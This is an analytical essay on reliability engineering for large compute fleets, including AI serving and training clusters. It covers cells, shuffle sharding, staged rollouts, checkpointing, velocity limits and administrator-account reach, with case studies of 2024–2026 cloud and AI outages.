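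Some of the remaining customers are also affected. Of the 28 pairs, 12 share one worker with the bad pair and 15 share none. So 43% of customers lose one of their two workers, and they will notice unless their software retries and the other worker has room. The six surviving workers each carry about 29% more traffic on average. AWS acknowledges that the operator can still lose a quarter of the service's capacity.

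The odds improve quickly with more workers. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. This gives about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to guarantee that no two domains share more than two servers. In a smaller example from Grafana Labs' *Configure shuffle sharding*, each customer uses 4 of 50 partitions, and any two customers have a 71% chance of sharing none. The drawback is that some partitions end up busier than others.

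An operator of AI models could also use shuffle sharding to protect customers from one another's traffic. A model with eight running copies has 28 possible pairs, as in the example above, and a request that crashes the serving software would then take down two copies instead of all eight. Shuffle sharding does not help against a fault in something that all the copies share, such as a bad software version. Nor does it help a synchronous training job, which needs all of its nodes at once.

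### What cells do to the average loss

Suppose one control plane runs a whole fleet and has a probability *p* of failing on any given day, and a failure takes down the whole fleet for that day. Now divide the fleet into *k* equal cells, each with its own control plane that also fails with probability *p*. Each failure takes down only 1/*k* of the fleet, but *k* control planes can now fail, so the expected daily loss is still *k* × *p* × 1/*k* = *p*. If *p* is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of the fleet per day for any number of cells.

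| Cells | Failures per year | Share of fleet lost each time | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 100% | 1% |
| 4 | 14.6 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 36.5 | 10% | 1% |

Splitting a fleet into ten cells trades rare total outages for frequent partial ones and gives the engineers on call ten times as many alarms. Most operators would still accept this, since a total outage leaves customers with nowhere to go and may disable the tools that engineers need for repairs. Cells run the same software and answer to the same administrators, so a shared cause is far more likely to take down all ten than ten coincidental failures. If each cell failed independently on one day in a hundred, the probability of all ten failing on the same day would be 1 in 10²⁰.

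Cells reduce the average loss if a cell's risk of failure grows with its size. If the risk is proportional to size, each of the *k* cells has a daily risk of *p*/*k*, and the average loss also falls to *p*/*k*. The overload at OpenAI in 2024 grew faster, with the square of the number of nodes. Limiting cell size also makes testing easier, because an operator whose largest cell has 2,000 nodes can afford a test cell of the same size, or at least simulate one.

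Cells also reduce the average loss if work can move from a failed cell to a healthy one. With ten cells running at no more than 90% of capacity, any nine can carry the whole load, and users notice a failure only for as long as the move takes. But moving work also means that failures in some cells can overload the others. If all ten run at 80%, one failure raises the other nine to 89%, a second raises the remaining eight to 100%, and a third pushes the last seven to 114%. Once the cells are overloaded, each failure makes the next more likely. The safest rule is to let a healthy cell accept redirected work only up to a fixed limit and refuse the rest, so that some users of the failed cells get errors while everyone else keeps their service.

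### Work in the wrong cell

On 9 July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a control-plane cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. Such work can better tolerate mistakes, but the cluster also managed some of the models that served customers. According to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025), requests to one model failed at a higher rate for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had many more errors for about 35 minutes.

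The separation limited the damage, since the write-up lists only some model endpoints and search as affected. It didn't protect the workloads that someone had put on the wrong side of it. OpenAI then added a safeguard to keep production models off that cluster and began moving the existing ones away. It also started work on a circuit breaker to prevent large unintended changes. An operator can find this kind of error before an outage by comparing a list of the workloads each control plane manages with a list of the workloads customers depend on.

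### A contained failure with wide effects

The Kinesis failure of 30 July 2024 began in a single cell and stayed there. It was one of the cells AWS reserves for its own services, and its workload was unusual: a very large number of shards (slices of data streams) that carried hardly any data.

At 9:09 am Pacific time AWS began a routine software deployment in the cell, which took servers out of service a few at a time. The cell's management system moved their shards to other servers and balanced the work by volume of data. Because these shards carried so little data, it gave a huge number of them to a few servers. Every server regularly sends a status report that lists each of its shards, and the reports from those few servers became so long that they delayed the reports from others. The management system then treated healthy servers as failed and moved their shards too. These moves overloaded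 the component that sets up secure connections, and by 2:45 pm requests to the cell were failing or slow. Service returned to normal at 9:37 pm.

Every other Kinesis cell kept working, so customers who used Kinesis directly had no trouble. But CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log-collection service, depended on the broken cell, and many other services depend on CloudWatch Logs. Some customers' programs on ECS, which runs software in containers, stopped responding because they were set to wait until each log message was delivered. Programs that could drop log messages ran normally.

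AWS had tested the new management system extensively and had run it in many cells for months, but this gave little evidence of how it would behave in a cell with a very different workload. Workloads also vary between cells in AI fleets. One cell may run a handful of enormous jobs while another runs thousands of tiny experiments, and these burden a scheduler in different ways. The incident also suggests that an important internal service should spread its work over several cells. If CloudWatch Logs had done so, part of its traffic would probably have continued.

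### Traffic that carried the failure

On 12 November 2026 a Microsoft outage spread as the 80% example describes. Exchange Online, the company's email service, receives connections through a set of gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent defect that made these servers unresponsive under increased load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft says the servers would normally have handled all three conditions without the defect.

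IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service. That alone gives each remaining server about 16% more work. When servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to the remaining capacity units, and those failed too. Once North America had no capacity left, the system sent users to other regions, which spread the disruption worldwide. At worst, more than 80% of North American servers were unresponsive. If all their traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each server there would have faced five times its normal load, before counting retries.

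Microsoft's gateways consist of thousands of capacity units, and isolation between the units and between regions should have contained the damage but did not. In a post reported by iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, company executive Charles Lamanna attributed this to "a separate issue", which he did not describe. Because the isolation did not work as designed, the outage is weak evidence against cells in general and better evidence that operators need to test isolation under overload.

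During the outage, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive switched to a second, differently built gateway system and recovered sooner than email, which could not switch. But the extra load on the email gateways had come from an automatic switch in the opposite direction about 15 hours earlier, when Teams had trouble with its usual gateway. In the account published in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Lamanna described such switches as a normal part of Microsoft's operations.

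Microsoft's Outlook outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Waiting users immediately overloaded the servers that came back, so engineers had to restore traffic gradually. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that the company now plans to make its failure zones smaller and to partition gateway capacity. Smaller zones will help only if the traffic system stops moving unlimited load between them.

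### Cells in one building

A fault at a shared site can take down every cell there, even if the software is divided perfectly. On 3 September 2026 an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis took the company's chatbot, Grok, offline for about three and a half hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company also apologised to unnamed "compute partners" but did not disclose the cause.

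Anthropic may have been one of them. In May it had agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centres, and its Claude models had errors that same morning. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the start of Claude's trouble at 6:23 am Pacific time, within minutes of Grok's, and the end at 9:16, about 50 minutes before Grok's. Anthropic also uses machines from Amazon and Google, so these times would fit it losing one site and moving its work to others. They would fit a coincidence equally well, and neither company has confirmed a link. OpenAI also had an outage that morning, which it attributed to a routing error that began at about 7:43.

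Whatever happened to Claude, SpaceXAI's apology shows that a failure at one landlord's site can affect several AI companies. A company that rents from several suppliers should therefore place its cells at different sites and check whether any two suppliers rent from the same landlord.

### Why training resists cells

Model serving divides easily into cells because each copy of a model runs separately. A frontier training run may need more nodes than any reasonable cell contains, and if it spans several cells, a failure in any one of them can stop it. If each of *m* cells independently has a daily probability *p* of such a failure, the chance that the run stops on a given day is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* at 1%, that is 5.9% for six cells and 18% for twenty. Smaller cells therefore protect other users' work but make the largest job less reliable.

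A fleet of 100,000 nodes would need twenty Kubernetes clusters at the usual limit of 5,000 nodes per cluster. Each cluster's scheduler would track only that cluster's machines, so engineers would need another tool to start one job in all twenty at the same moment. Cloud companies have therefore worked hard to make single clusters larger.

In July 2025 Amazon announced support for up to 100,000 nodes in one cluster of EKS, its managed version of Kubernetes. That is enough for 800,000 Nvidia GPUs or 1.6 million of Amazon's Trainium chips. Ordinary Kubernetes records the state of a cluster in a database called etcd, whose copies vote on every change. Amazon's engineers moved the voting to an internal replication service and the database from network disks into memory. They also put the busiest kinds of record in separate databases.

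Google reported in November 2025 that it had run an experimental cluster of 130,000 nodes on its GKE service, twice the number it officially supported. It replaced etcd with a store built on Spanner, Google's distributed database, and served many more API reads from the API servers' memory. The nodes create a heavy load before any job starts, because each one renews a small record every ten seconds to show that it is still running, which adds up to 13,000 updates a second.

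These designs remove a bottleneck, but a failure can still affect the whole cluster. Amazon's large clusters divide their data among separate databases by type of record. Every job needs most of the types, so losing one database could harm every job in the cluster. Physalia divides its data by disk instead, so losing one cell harms only the users of one disk.

An operator of such a cluster also cannot afford a full-size test cluster, so it has to rely on simulation. It depends on storage software that it cannot run elsewhere, because both companies keep theirs private. The largest fleets may need several clusters anyway. Google's engineers expected platforms beyond 100,000 nodes to spread across data centres because of the electricity that so many accelerators need.

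### How often large training jobs fail

The 5.9% looks less alarming beside the rate at which hardware stops large jobs. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters of 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. Large jobs had 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days on the bigger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller. From the bigger cluster's rate, they project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072.

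They also report an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, but their own failure rate gives about 29 hours at that size. It gives about 7 hours at 4,096 GPUs, so the 7.9 hours may be for larger jobs.

Meta has published enough figures to roughly compare several generations of hardware. The last column converts each figure to its equivalent for a job on 100,000 GPUs.

| Cluster or run | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs |
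|---|---|---|
| Larger research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster (Kokolis and colleagues) | 82,000 | 49 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| 100,000-GPU training (Salpekar and colleagues) | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Muse Wonder, after fixes (Lee and colleagues) | 54,000 | 32 minutes |

The five rows count failures slightly differently and all come from one company, so other operators may do better or worse. The rates also change over time. On the larger research cluster, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 node-days within a year, as engineers fixed some faults and others appeared. Even so, all five rows suggest that a job on 100,000 GPUs would average less than an hour between failures.

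### Checkpoints

A job that fails goes back to its last checkpoint, so on average it loses half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time it takes to restart. Kokolis and colleagues turn this into a formula for the share of time that a long, high-priority job spends making progress:

share ≈ (1 − *λ*(*u* + *c*/2)) / (1 + *w*/*c*)

Here *λ* is the number of failures per hour, *u* is the restart time, *c* is the interval between checkpoints, and *w* is the training time lost to saving each one. A job on 16,384 GPUs fails 0.55 times an hour. Suppose that a restart takes 10 minutes and saving a checkpoint takes one minute away from training. With hourly checkpoints, which were typical of larger jobs on these clusters, the job makes progress about 62% of the time. With a checkpoint every 15 minutes, this rises to about 79%. Much shorter intervals don't help, because saving takes up too much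 time.

The formula doesn't work at 131,072 GPUs because it assumes that the time between failures is much longer than the time lost to each one. A job of that size would run for a full hour without a failure about once in 85 attempts, so with hourly checkpoints it would make almost no progress. It has to save more often, restart faster, or keep running when part of it fails. Meta's training replicas take the last approach.

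Google shortened restarts another way, according to its 2023 report on the first Gemini models. The training runs spanned several data centres and kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory. After a hardware failure, the job copied the state from an intact replica instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. Productive time in the largest job rose to 97%, from 85% for earlier models.

Failures also spread through a shared scheduler to jobs on healthy machines. On Meta's research clusters, large jobs have priority, so when one fails and restarts, the scheduler may stop smaller jobs to make room. One job with 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. On the larger cluster, such interruptions accounted for 16% of the computing time lost to hardware failures. A separate cell for large jobs would have protected the smaller ones but left some machines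 idle.

### Replicas that match the cells

These failure rates weaken the reliability argument for one very large cluster. A 16,384-GPU job with 15-minute checkpoints has about 13 hardware failures a day and loses about 17.5 minutes to each, or nearly four hours a day. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 lasted about four hours and 20 minutes. If the job spans six cells, each with a 1% daily risk of failure, and any cell failure stops it for that long, the expected loss from cell failures is 15 minutes a day. The 1% is an assumption, since no operator publishes the true rate, but it would have to be many times higher for cell failures to matter as much as hardware failures.

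A job that can keep running without one of its replicas could reduce this loss. If it places one replica in each of the six cells, a cell failure slows it by a sixth instead of stopping it. The average loss for a full-day failure then returns to 1%, the same as for a job in one cell.

For a training job to span several cells, each replica must fit within one cell, and the replicas' consensus service must not depend on any one cell's control plane. The links between cells must also be fast enough for the replicas to exchange results. Meta's replicas of several thousand GPUs fit well in cells of a few hundred to a thousand nodes.

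An operator without fault-tolerant training can still use cells by storing checkpoints where another cell can read them. When a cell fails, its job restarts in another cell, if that cell is large enough, and displaces less urgent work. The checkpoint storage needs its own control plane, or the failure that stops the job will also make its checkpoints inaccessible.

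## Changes that reach the whole fleet at once

Cells fail independently only if they get their instructions independently, and most operators feed every cell from a few shared sources, such as configuration stores, software update services and tools that schedule network maintenance. A bad instruction from one of these sources reaches all the cells at about the same time. Suppose an operator writes 50 records a day to a store that every cell reads, and one record in 10,000 takes down any cell that reads it. The fleet will have a total outage about every 200 days, however many cells it has.

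Physical faults still cause many of the largest outages. Financial Express (2026) gives causes for nine major cloud incidents between January and November 2026, and seven of them began with power failures, overheating or drone strikes. A power failure usually stays at one site, so work can move elsewhere, but a bad change can reach every site and leave no healthy one to move the work to.

### Code, configuration, policy data and host updates

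Engineers change a running fleet in four main ways. They release code (new versions of programs), edit configuration (the settings that programs read), and write policy data (the records that programs consult while they work, such as who may use a service and how much). They also update hosts by replacing the operating system, drivers or firmware.

Large operators usually release code in a phased rollout. They install it in a few parts of the fleet, wait for a period called bake time to see whether anything breaks, and then continue. The other kinds of change often skip these stages. Policy data changes all day because customers expect a new quota to take effect at once, and few people think of adding a record as a release. Host updates often come through the operating system's own update service, which the deployment pipeline doesn't control.

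*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a company programme to roll out configuration changes in the controlled way it already rolled out software releases. Until that work was finished, a change to a customer's internet addresses took effect across Cloudflare's whole network immediately.

After a telemetry service took down its clusters in December 2024, OpenAI promised phased rollouts for all infrastructure configuration. On 10 June 2025, an operating-system update cut many of its GPU servers off from the network. Two weeks later, an incorrect routing rule caused most requests to OpenAI's chat API to fail for 13 minutes. In *Increased errors in the API* (2025), OpenAI then promised staged rollouts for network configuration, which its December promise should already have covered.

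AI services also have shared components that other services lack. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that screens requests to all Gemini models. Customers of Google's Vertex AI service got errors on every version of Gemini it offered for almost two hours, because the separate models and their copies all depended on the same filter.

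### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Every outside request to a Google Cloud service passes through Service Control, a program that checks permissions and quotas. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, much like a cell. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copied quota and policy records between the regional databases almost instantly.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The new code could not handle missing values, but the rollout did not reveal this because the check ran only on a kind of policy record that did not exist yet. The code had an off switch but no feature flag, a setting that keeps new code inactive until engineers turn it on for a few users at a time.

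At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update inserted a policy record with blank fields. Within seconds, the databases copied it around the world. Service Control read the record in each region, ran the new check for the first time and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same record and crashed again.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The off switch was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40 minutes. Even so, Google's status updates, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), put the recovery of all regions but one at 12:48 pm.

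The exception was us-central1, in Iowa, where so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not given them randomised exponential backoff, which makes each program wait a random time before it retries, and wait longer after every failure. Engineers had to send some of the load to other databases and limit how many copies could start. The region took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

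Existing virtual machines kept running. Vertex AI's prediction service, which answers requests using AI models, was the last product to recover, at 6:18 pm. The last two regions to recover were in Europe and Asia, where Service Control had been working normally for hours. Google has not explained the delay, though model servers are slow to restart because each has to load a large model.

Running in several zones did not help customers. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) explains that the software company runs in three Google zones and can normally steer traffic away from a bad one. This time all three failed equally, so its engineers could do little but wait.

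Although the outage had a single cause, its symptoms varied. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, recorded timeouts, server errors and permission denials, while some regions still responded normally. ThousandEyes concluded that the permission records were corrupt, but Google's account mentions only quota policies.

A program that cannot complete a check must either refuse the request (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Google plans to split Service Control into modules that fail open. This makes sense for quota checks, because the worst result is some excess usage. Permission checks need a different rule, because one that failed open would let strangers into customers' data.

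### OpenAI, 10 June 2025

Two days before Google's outage, OpenAI lost the use of a large number of its cloud-hosted GPU servers because of an automatic daily operating-system update. At 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June, the update restarted the program that manages the servers' network settings. That program conflicted with a networking agent that OpenAI runs on the same machines, and the servers lost all their network routes. The GPUs still worked, but no requests could reach them.

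At 1:45 am the error rate was still around 5%, while engineers spread the load over the remaining servers. OpenAI reports that error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API between 2 am and 8 am, but doesn't explain the increase. Demand from Europe and the eastern United States was probably rising during those hours, so the missing capacity would have caused more errors.

OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the connections, so at 2 am its engineers began reinstalling the servers from a standard disk image. At 6:49 am they deployed automation to restart the rest. The major API models were working by 9:40 am, and everything had recovered by 3 pm, more than 15 hours after the update.

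An updater that runs daily on every server in effect rolls out each update in a single stage. There is also no central way to stop the rollout, because each server fetches the update for itself. Operators can roll out updates in stages by copying them into an internal store and releasing them from there to a few servers at a time. OpenAI switched off automatic updates on its GPU servers and now applies updates on a controlled schedule.

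### Maintenance on the wrong machines

A routine maintenance job can cause an outage if it runs on too many machines. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had errors for much of the day. OpenAI (2026) traces them to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system extended a routine network job to more devices than intended. OpenAI doesn't name the provider, but it was almost certainly Microsoft. Azure's West US region, in California, lost its outside connections in the same minute that OpenAI's errors began, and both companies give the same time for the end of the repair.

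*The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers isolate part of the network. Software converts their request into instructions for machines, and safety checks confirm that at least one of two redundant paths stays up. In this case, a bug in the conversion marked extra devices for maintenance. The system then removed the routes between a data centre and Microsoft's wide-area network, which blocked traffic into and out of the whole region. Programs running entirely inside the region generally kept working, according to Petri's news report *Microsoft*. Engineers took three hours to connect the symptoms to the maintenance and begin undoing it.

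Microsoft has not explained how the faulty instructions got past the safety checks. Perhaps the checks examined the original request, which was harmless, while the system acted on the converted version. A scope check should therefore compare the final list of targets with the request just before the tool acts. If an engineer asked to isolate four devices and the list has 40, the tool should stop and require confirmation.

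OpenAI's services had largely recovered by 11:16 am Pacific time when the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks began dropping traffic in additional regions. These defences look for sudden floods of requests, and traffic returning after an outage can resemble one, but OpenAI does not say what triggered them. OpenAI's engineers had to get the provider to lift the defences, and service returned to normal at 2:26 pm.

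Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar mistake the company had made in February. A security policy was meant to switch off anonymous access to some of Microsoft's own storage accounts. A data synchronisation fault put the wrong accounts on the policy's list, including some that had to allow anonymous access because other Azure services downloaded software from them. For about six and a half hours, customers in several regions could not reliably create virtual machines or add Kubernetes nodes.

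Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 happened because a new cleanup task sent a filter without a value. The task was meant to request only the address ranges that customers wanted removed, but the server returned every customer-owned range, and the task began deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges, and some customers stayed offline for hours. The blog Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that the task, which Cloudflare had written to replace a risky manual job, was itself a reliability measure.

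### How long to wait between stages

Bake time protects the rest of the fleet only if a fault shows itself before the next stage starts. Suppose *C* is the longest time that a cache, a credential or a periodic job can hide the fault, and *D* is the time that monitoring then needs to detect it. The wait *W* after each stage must satisfy

*W* > *C* + *D*

In OpenAI's December 2024 outage, the rollout of a faulty service took 29 minutes, from 2:51 to 3:20 pm, and DNS caches hid the failures for up to 20 minutes. OpenAI says only that it has hundreds of clusters. If it had 300 and changed them at an even pace, about 200 would have had the faulty service when the first caches expired, and about 230 by the first alert at 3:13 pm. That alert came 22 minutes after the rollout began, which is consistent with 20 minutes of caching plus two of detection. Engineers identified the cause four minutes before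 the rollout finished.

Suppose OpenAI had changed the same 300 clusters in stages of 3, 30, 100 and 167, with a fixed wait after each of the first three stages. The table excludes the time it takes to install the service.

| Rollout | Total time | Clusters changed by the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 29 minutes | about 230 |
| Four stages, 10-minute waits | 30 minutes | 133 |
| Four stages, 30-minute waits | 90 minutes | 3 |

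Ten-minute waits are shorter than *C*, so two more stages start while the caches still hide the fault. Half-hour waits would have taken OpenAI an extra hour and limited the damage to about 1% of its clusters, provided those three clusters included a large one.

Better monitoring can shorten the wait. The API servers were overloaded long before the caches expired, but during the rollout OpenAI monitored the health of its services and paid too little attention to the clusters. If the rollout had stopped when API server load jumped, *C* would have been close to zero.

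The rule that each stage must outlast caches and credentials conflicts with static stability, which relies on both lasting a long time. If a training job's storage credentials last a day, a change that breaks their renewal may go unnoticed for a day. Each stage would then have to last more than a day, and a four-stage rollout would take more than three days to reach its last stage. Engineers can avoid this wait by clearing the caches, renewing the credentials, rebooting a node and starting a new job in the first stage.

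Operators should make fleet-wide changes only in small stages. On 29 September 2026, a planned software deployment cleared an internal service's caches in Azure's Sweden Central region during peak hours. Two other defects made matters worse, and load on the service behind the caches rose to about 20 times its normal level. Microsoft says Azure OpenAI customers in the region got errors for almost six hours.

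### What the early stages must exercise

Google's faulty code had been running for two weeks before it crashed, and a longer wait would not have helped because the early rollout stages never gave the new check any data. Before releasing the code, engineers could have inserted test policy records, some with blank fields, in one region, but only if they had also stopped the databases from copying those records to other regions.

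The early stages of a rollout can also be too small to reveal a fault. In March 2026, Microsoft turned on settings for the GPT-5.2 model that the software running it did not yet support. The company rolled out the change region by region, but the first regions had too few copies of the model for the fault to show. By the time engineers understood the impact, the change was everywhere. Monitoring detected the problem only after 59 minutes, partly because the failed requests returned an error code that normally means the customer made a mistake.

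Each stage of a rollout needs enough traffic to reveal a fault. If a fault breaks a fraction *f* of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*f*. A fault that breaks one request in 100,000 therefore needs 300,000 requests, which takes 50 minutes at 100 requests a second. In practice a stage needs more, because a single failure is easy to miss among ordinary errors.

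Whether a defect causes trouble can depend on a region's size as well as its traffic. On 24 April 2026 a defect in an Azure networking service disrupted the creation of new virtual machines in the East US region. Microsoft had already installed the same version in other regions without trouble. The defect slowed the rebuilding of data copies, which mattered only in the very large zones of East US. Operators often begin with their smallest region because a failure there does the least harm, but they should include a large one early, even if only as the second stage.

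A small first stage is especially misleading for synchronous training. A driver that works on one node may fail when thousands of GPUs exchange data, so engineers need to run a real multi-node job on the updated machines. They also can't update a running job a few nodes at a time without mixing driver versions. An operator that trains in replicas, as Meta does, could update one replica and compare its speed and error rate with the others before updating the next.

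### Velocity limits, feature flags and rollback

Some changes have to spread quickly. An operator that discovers a stolen account wants to cancel its rights everywhere within seconds, and staged copying would give the thief more time. A velocity limit suits such cases because it restricts how many things a tool may change in a given period without slowing the spread of each change. The tool could cancel one account immediately, but the limit would stop it from cancelling 10,000 in the same period.

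Cloudflare's cleanup task deleted about 22 address ranges a minute, so removing all 4,306 would have taken more than three hours. This slowness accidentally acted as a weak velocity limit. A deliberate limit of, say, 20 removals an hour would have stopped the task in less than a minute, and staff could have handled any larger request by hand. Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker to stop changes that are too fast or too broad, and AWS planned a velocity control for its load balancers after its October 2025 outage. Cloudflare has since reported finishing its resilience programme, with a new tool called Snapstone for safer configuration changes.

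Choosing the limit is the hard part. If it is too low, it will block legitimate emergency actions, such as moving all work out of a burning building. Engineers then need a way to override it, and under pressure they may get used to doing so. A limit set somewhat above the level of the busiest normal day should rarely interrupt anyone.

Feature flags let engineers install code without turning it on. Google now intends to put every change to critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, so that engineers can turn it on region by region. But a flag is itself configuration, and an engineer who turns it on everywhere at once exposes the whole fleet to any fault in the change. Flags also multiply the combinations that need testing. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and Microsoft's GPT-5.2 failure came from one untested pairing of a setting and a software version.

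Automatic rollback returns the changed machines to their previous version when their health declines. It works best early, when there is little to undo. Microsoft took three hours to decide to roll back the GPT-5.2 settings, and the rollback took nearly 15 more. In East US, the networking service rolled back in stages to protect the parts that still worked, which took almost four hours in one zone. Engineers believed another zone had recovered, but its rollback had never finished, and the fault returned six hours later.

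Rollback can't restore data that a change deleted. When a Cloudflare cleanup task removed customers' addresses, customers could bring most of them back from a control panel. For about 300 ranges, though, the task had also removed the settings that connected them to a service, and engineers had to push those settings to every machine again. Cloudflare's answer is to take snapshots of its configuration and apply them like software releases, so it can quickly return to an earlier one.

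Machines can store their last good configuration locally and use it when they cannot get one from the control plane. During a failure of Azure's network gateways on 30 September 2026, some gateways restarted and could not get their configuration from an overloaded control plane. After about 30 minutes, they loaded the saved copy and reconnected without help from engineers. A shorter wait would have shortened the outage, at some risk of using old settings when the control plane was only slow. A saved copy would have helped with Google's blank record only if Service Control had rejected the new record and kept the old one.

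### Security patches

Security staff may object that staged rollouts leave a known hole open for longer. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the operating system, every hour of bake time gives them another hour to use it. OpenAI's decision to switch off daily updates on its GPU servers has the same drawback, because patches no longer arrive unless someone schedules them.

Stopping updates altogether also carries a risk. The gateway failure of 30 September began when a temporary pause on operating-system updates expired. Many gateways resumed updating within a short period, and their restarts overloaded the control plane, which an earlier change had already slowed down. Updates normally move to the second of two redundant gateways only when the first is working again. But the system marked gateways as healthy before they had restored their network routes, so some customers lost both.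 Azure listed 33 regions as affected. Microsoft is now changing its process to resume paused updates in stages, and it plans to make the health checks stricter by March 2027.

Urgent security patches usually go through the same stages as ordinary updates, but with shorter waits. An ordinary host update might wait a day after each of its first three stages and take more than three days in total. An urgent patch could go through the same four stages with half-hour waits and finish in about 90 minutes plus installation time. Engineers force cache refreshes and reboots in the first stage so that any faults they trigger can appear during the short waits. The extra 90 minutes is worth accepting if a bad patch could disconnect every GPU server, as OpenAI's did to many of its own. The company can also close the security hole temporarily while the patch spreads, for example by blocking the vulnerable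 service at the network's edge.

Reboots are the larger obstacle in a training cluster, because a patch that requires one stops a synchronous job. Engineers should save a checkpoint just before the reboot, or patch one replica at a time if the job can continue without that replica. Operators should also send some routine updates through the fast lane for urgent patches every month, because a lane that staff use only in emergencies may have broken since the last one. They should require a second person to approve its use, or impatient teams will start to send ordinary changes through it.

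## What one administrator account can reach

Phased rollouts and velocity limits protect a fleet from engineers' mistakes. They protect it much less from an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account, because that account may be able to skip the stages or raise the limits. The possible damage therefore depends on how much of the fleet the account can control.

### Direct permissions and reach

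An administrator account's reach is everything it can control, either directly or through other systems it can change. An access list shows only the direct part. To find the rest, an engineer can draw the fleet as a diagram, with an arrow from system A to system B whenever control of A is enough to gain control of B, for example because A stores a working password for B. Following the arrows from the systems the account controls directly shows every other system it can reach. An intruder who steals the account could take control of all of them.

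Suppose a cluster has 4,000 nodes that all boot from one operating system image, and one engineer's account has permission only to edit that image.

| Step | What the account controls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The node image | Direct permission |
| 2 | Every node | Each node runs whatever the image contains after its next reboot |
| 3 | Storage credentials | Nodes hold them so that jobs can read and write data |
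| 4 | Checkpoints and model weights | The storage system accepts those credentials |

If the servers that run the scheduler and the identity service boot from the same image, the account can reach those servers too, and through them every other account. A reviewer who counted permissions might still rank it below a storage administrator's account that has dozens of rights over one team's data.

If nodes reboot about once a month at an even rate, the cluster has 133 reboots a day, or one every 11 minutes, so the intruder would not have to wait long. When all nodes share one storage credential, the first node to reboot is enough to expose every checkpoint. Releasing new images in stages would limit how many machines an intruder could wipe, but it would not protect the checkpoints.

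Giving each job a credential valid only for its own data offers little protection once many nodes are compromised. In a cluster running 20 jobs on 200 nodes each, one compromised node exposes 5% of the data. Ten nodes picked at random expose about 40% on average, and the 133 nodes that reboot on the first day expose nearly all of it. The separate credentials do give the operator several hours to notice the compromise.

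An operator can also close a route to the nodes by having them refuse any image that a separate service has not signed. Editing an image is then no longer enough to reach the nodes. But if the service signs whatever the build system sends it, an engineer who can change what the build system sends can still reach them. Similarly, a help-desk account that can reset users' passwords can reach whatever those users can reach, unless a second login factor blocks it.

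Some security specialists already think in roughly these terms. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, quoted in TechTarget's *CIOs must now model war as an enterprise risk*, says organisations are starting to focus on "what level of control leads to destructive impact" instead of on the type of attacker. The diagram goes out of date whenever someone installs a tool or grants a right. It also leaves out software flaws that nobody has found yet, so it shows only the minimum reach.

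### Stryker, 11 March 2026

Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment, manages its employees' laptops and phones with Microsoft Intune, which lets administrators install software and erase lost devices. On 11 March 2026, attackers apparently used the erase command on devices across much of the company at once.

The fullest account comes from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer, and is summarised in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). According to the source, the attackers took over an administrator account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's identity service. They wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 am UTC, or about 440 a minute. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026) had reported, also from an anonymous source, that the attackers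 used Microsoft Intune. Cisco's security researchers thought this was likely, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*.

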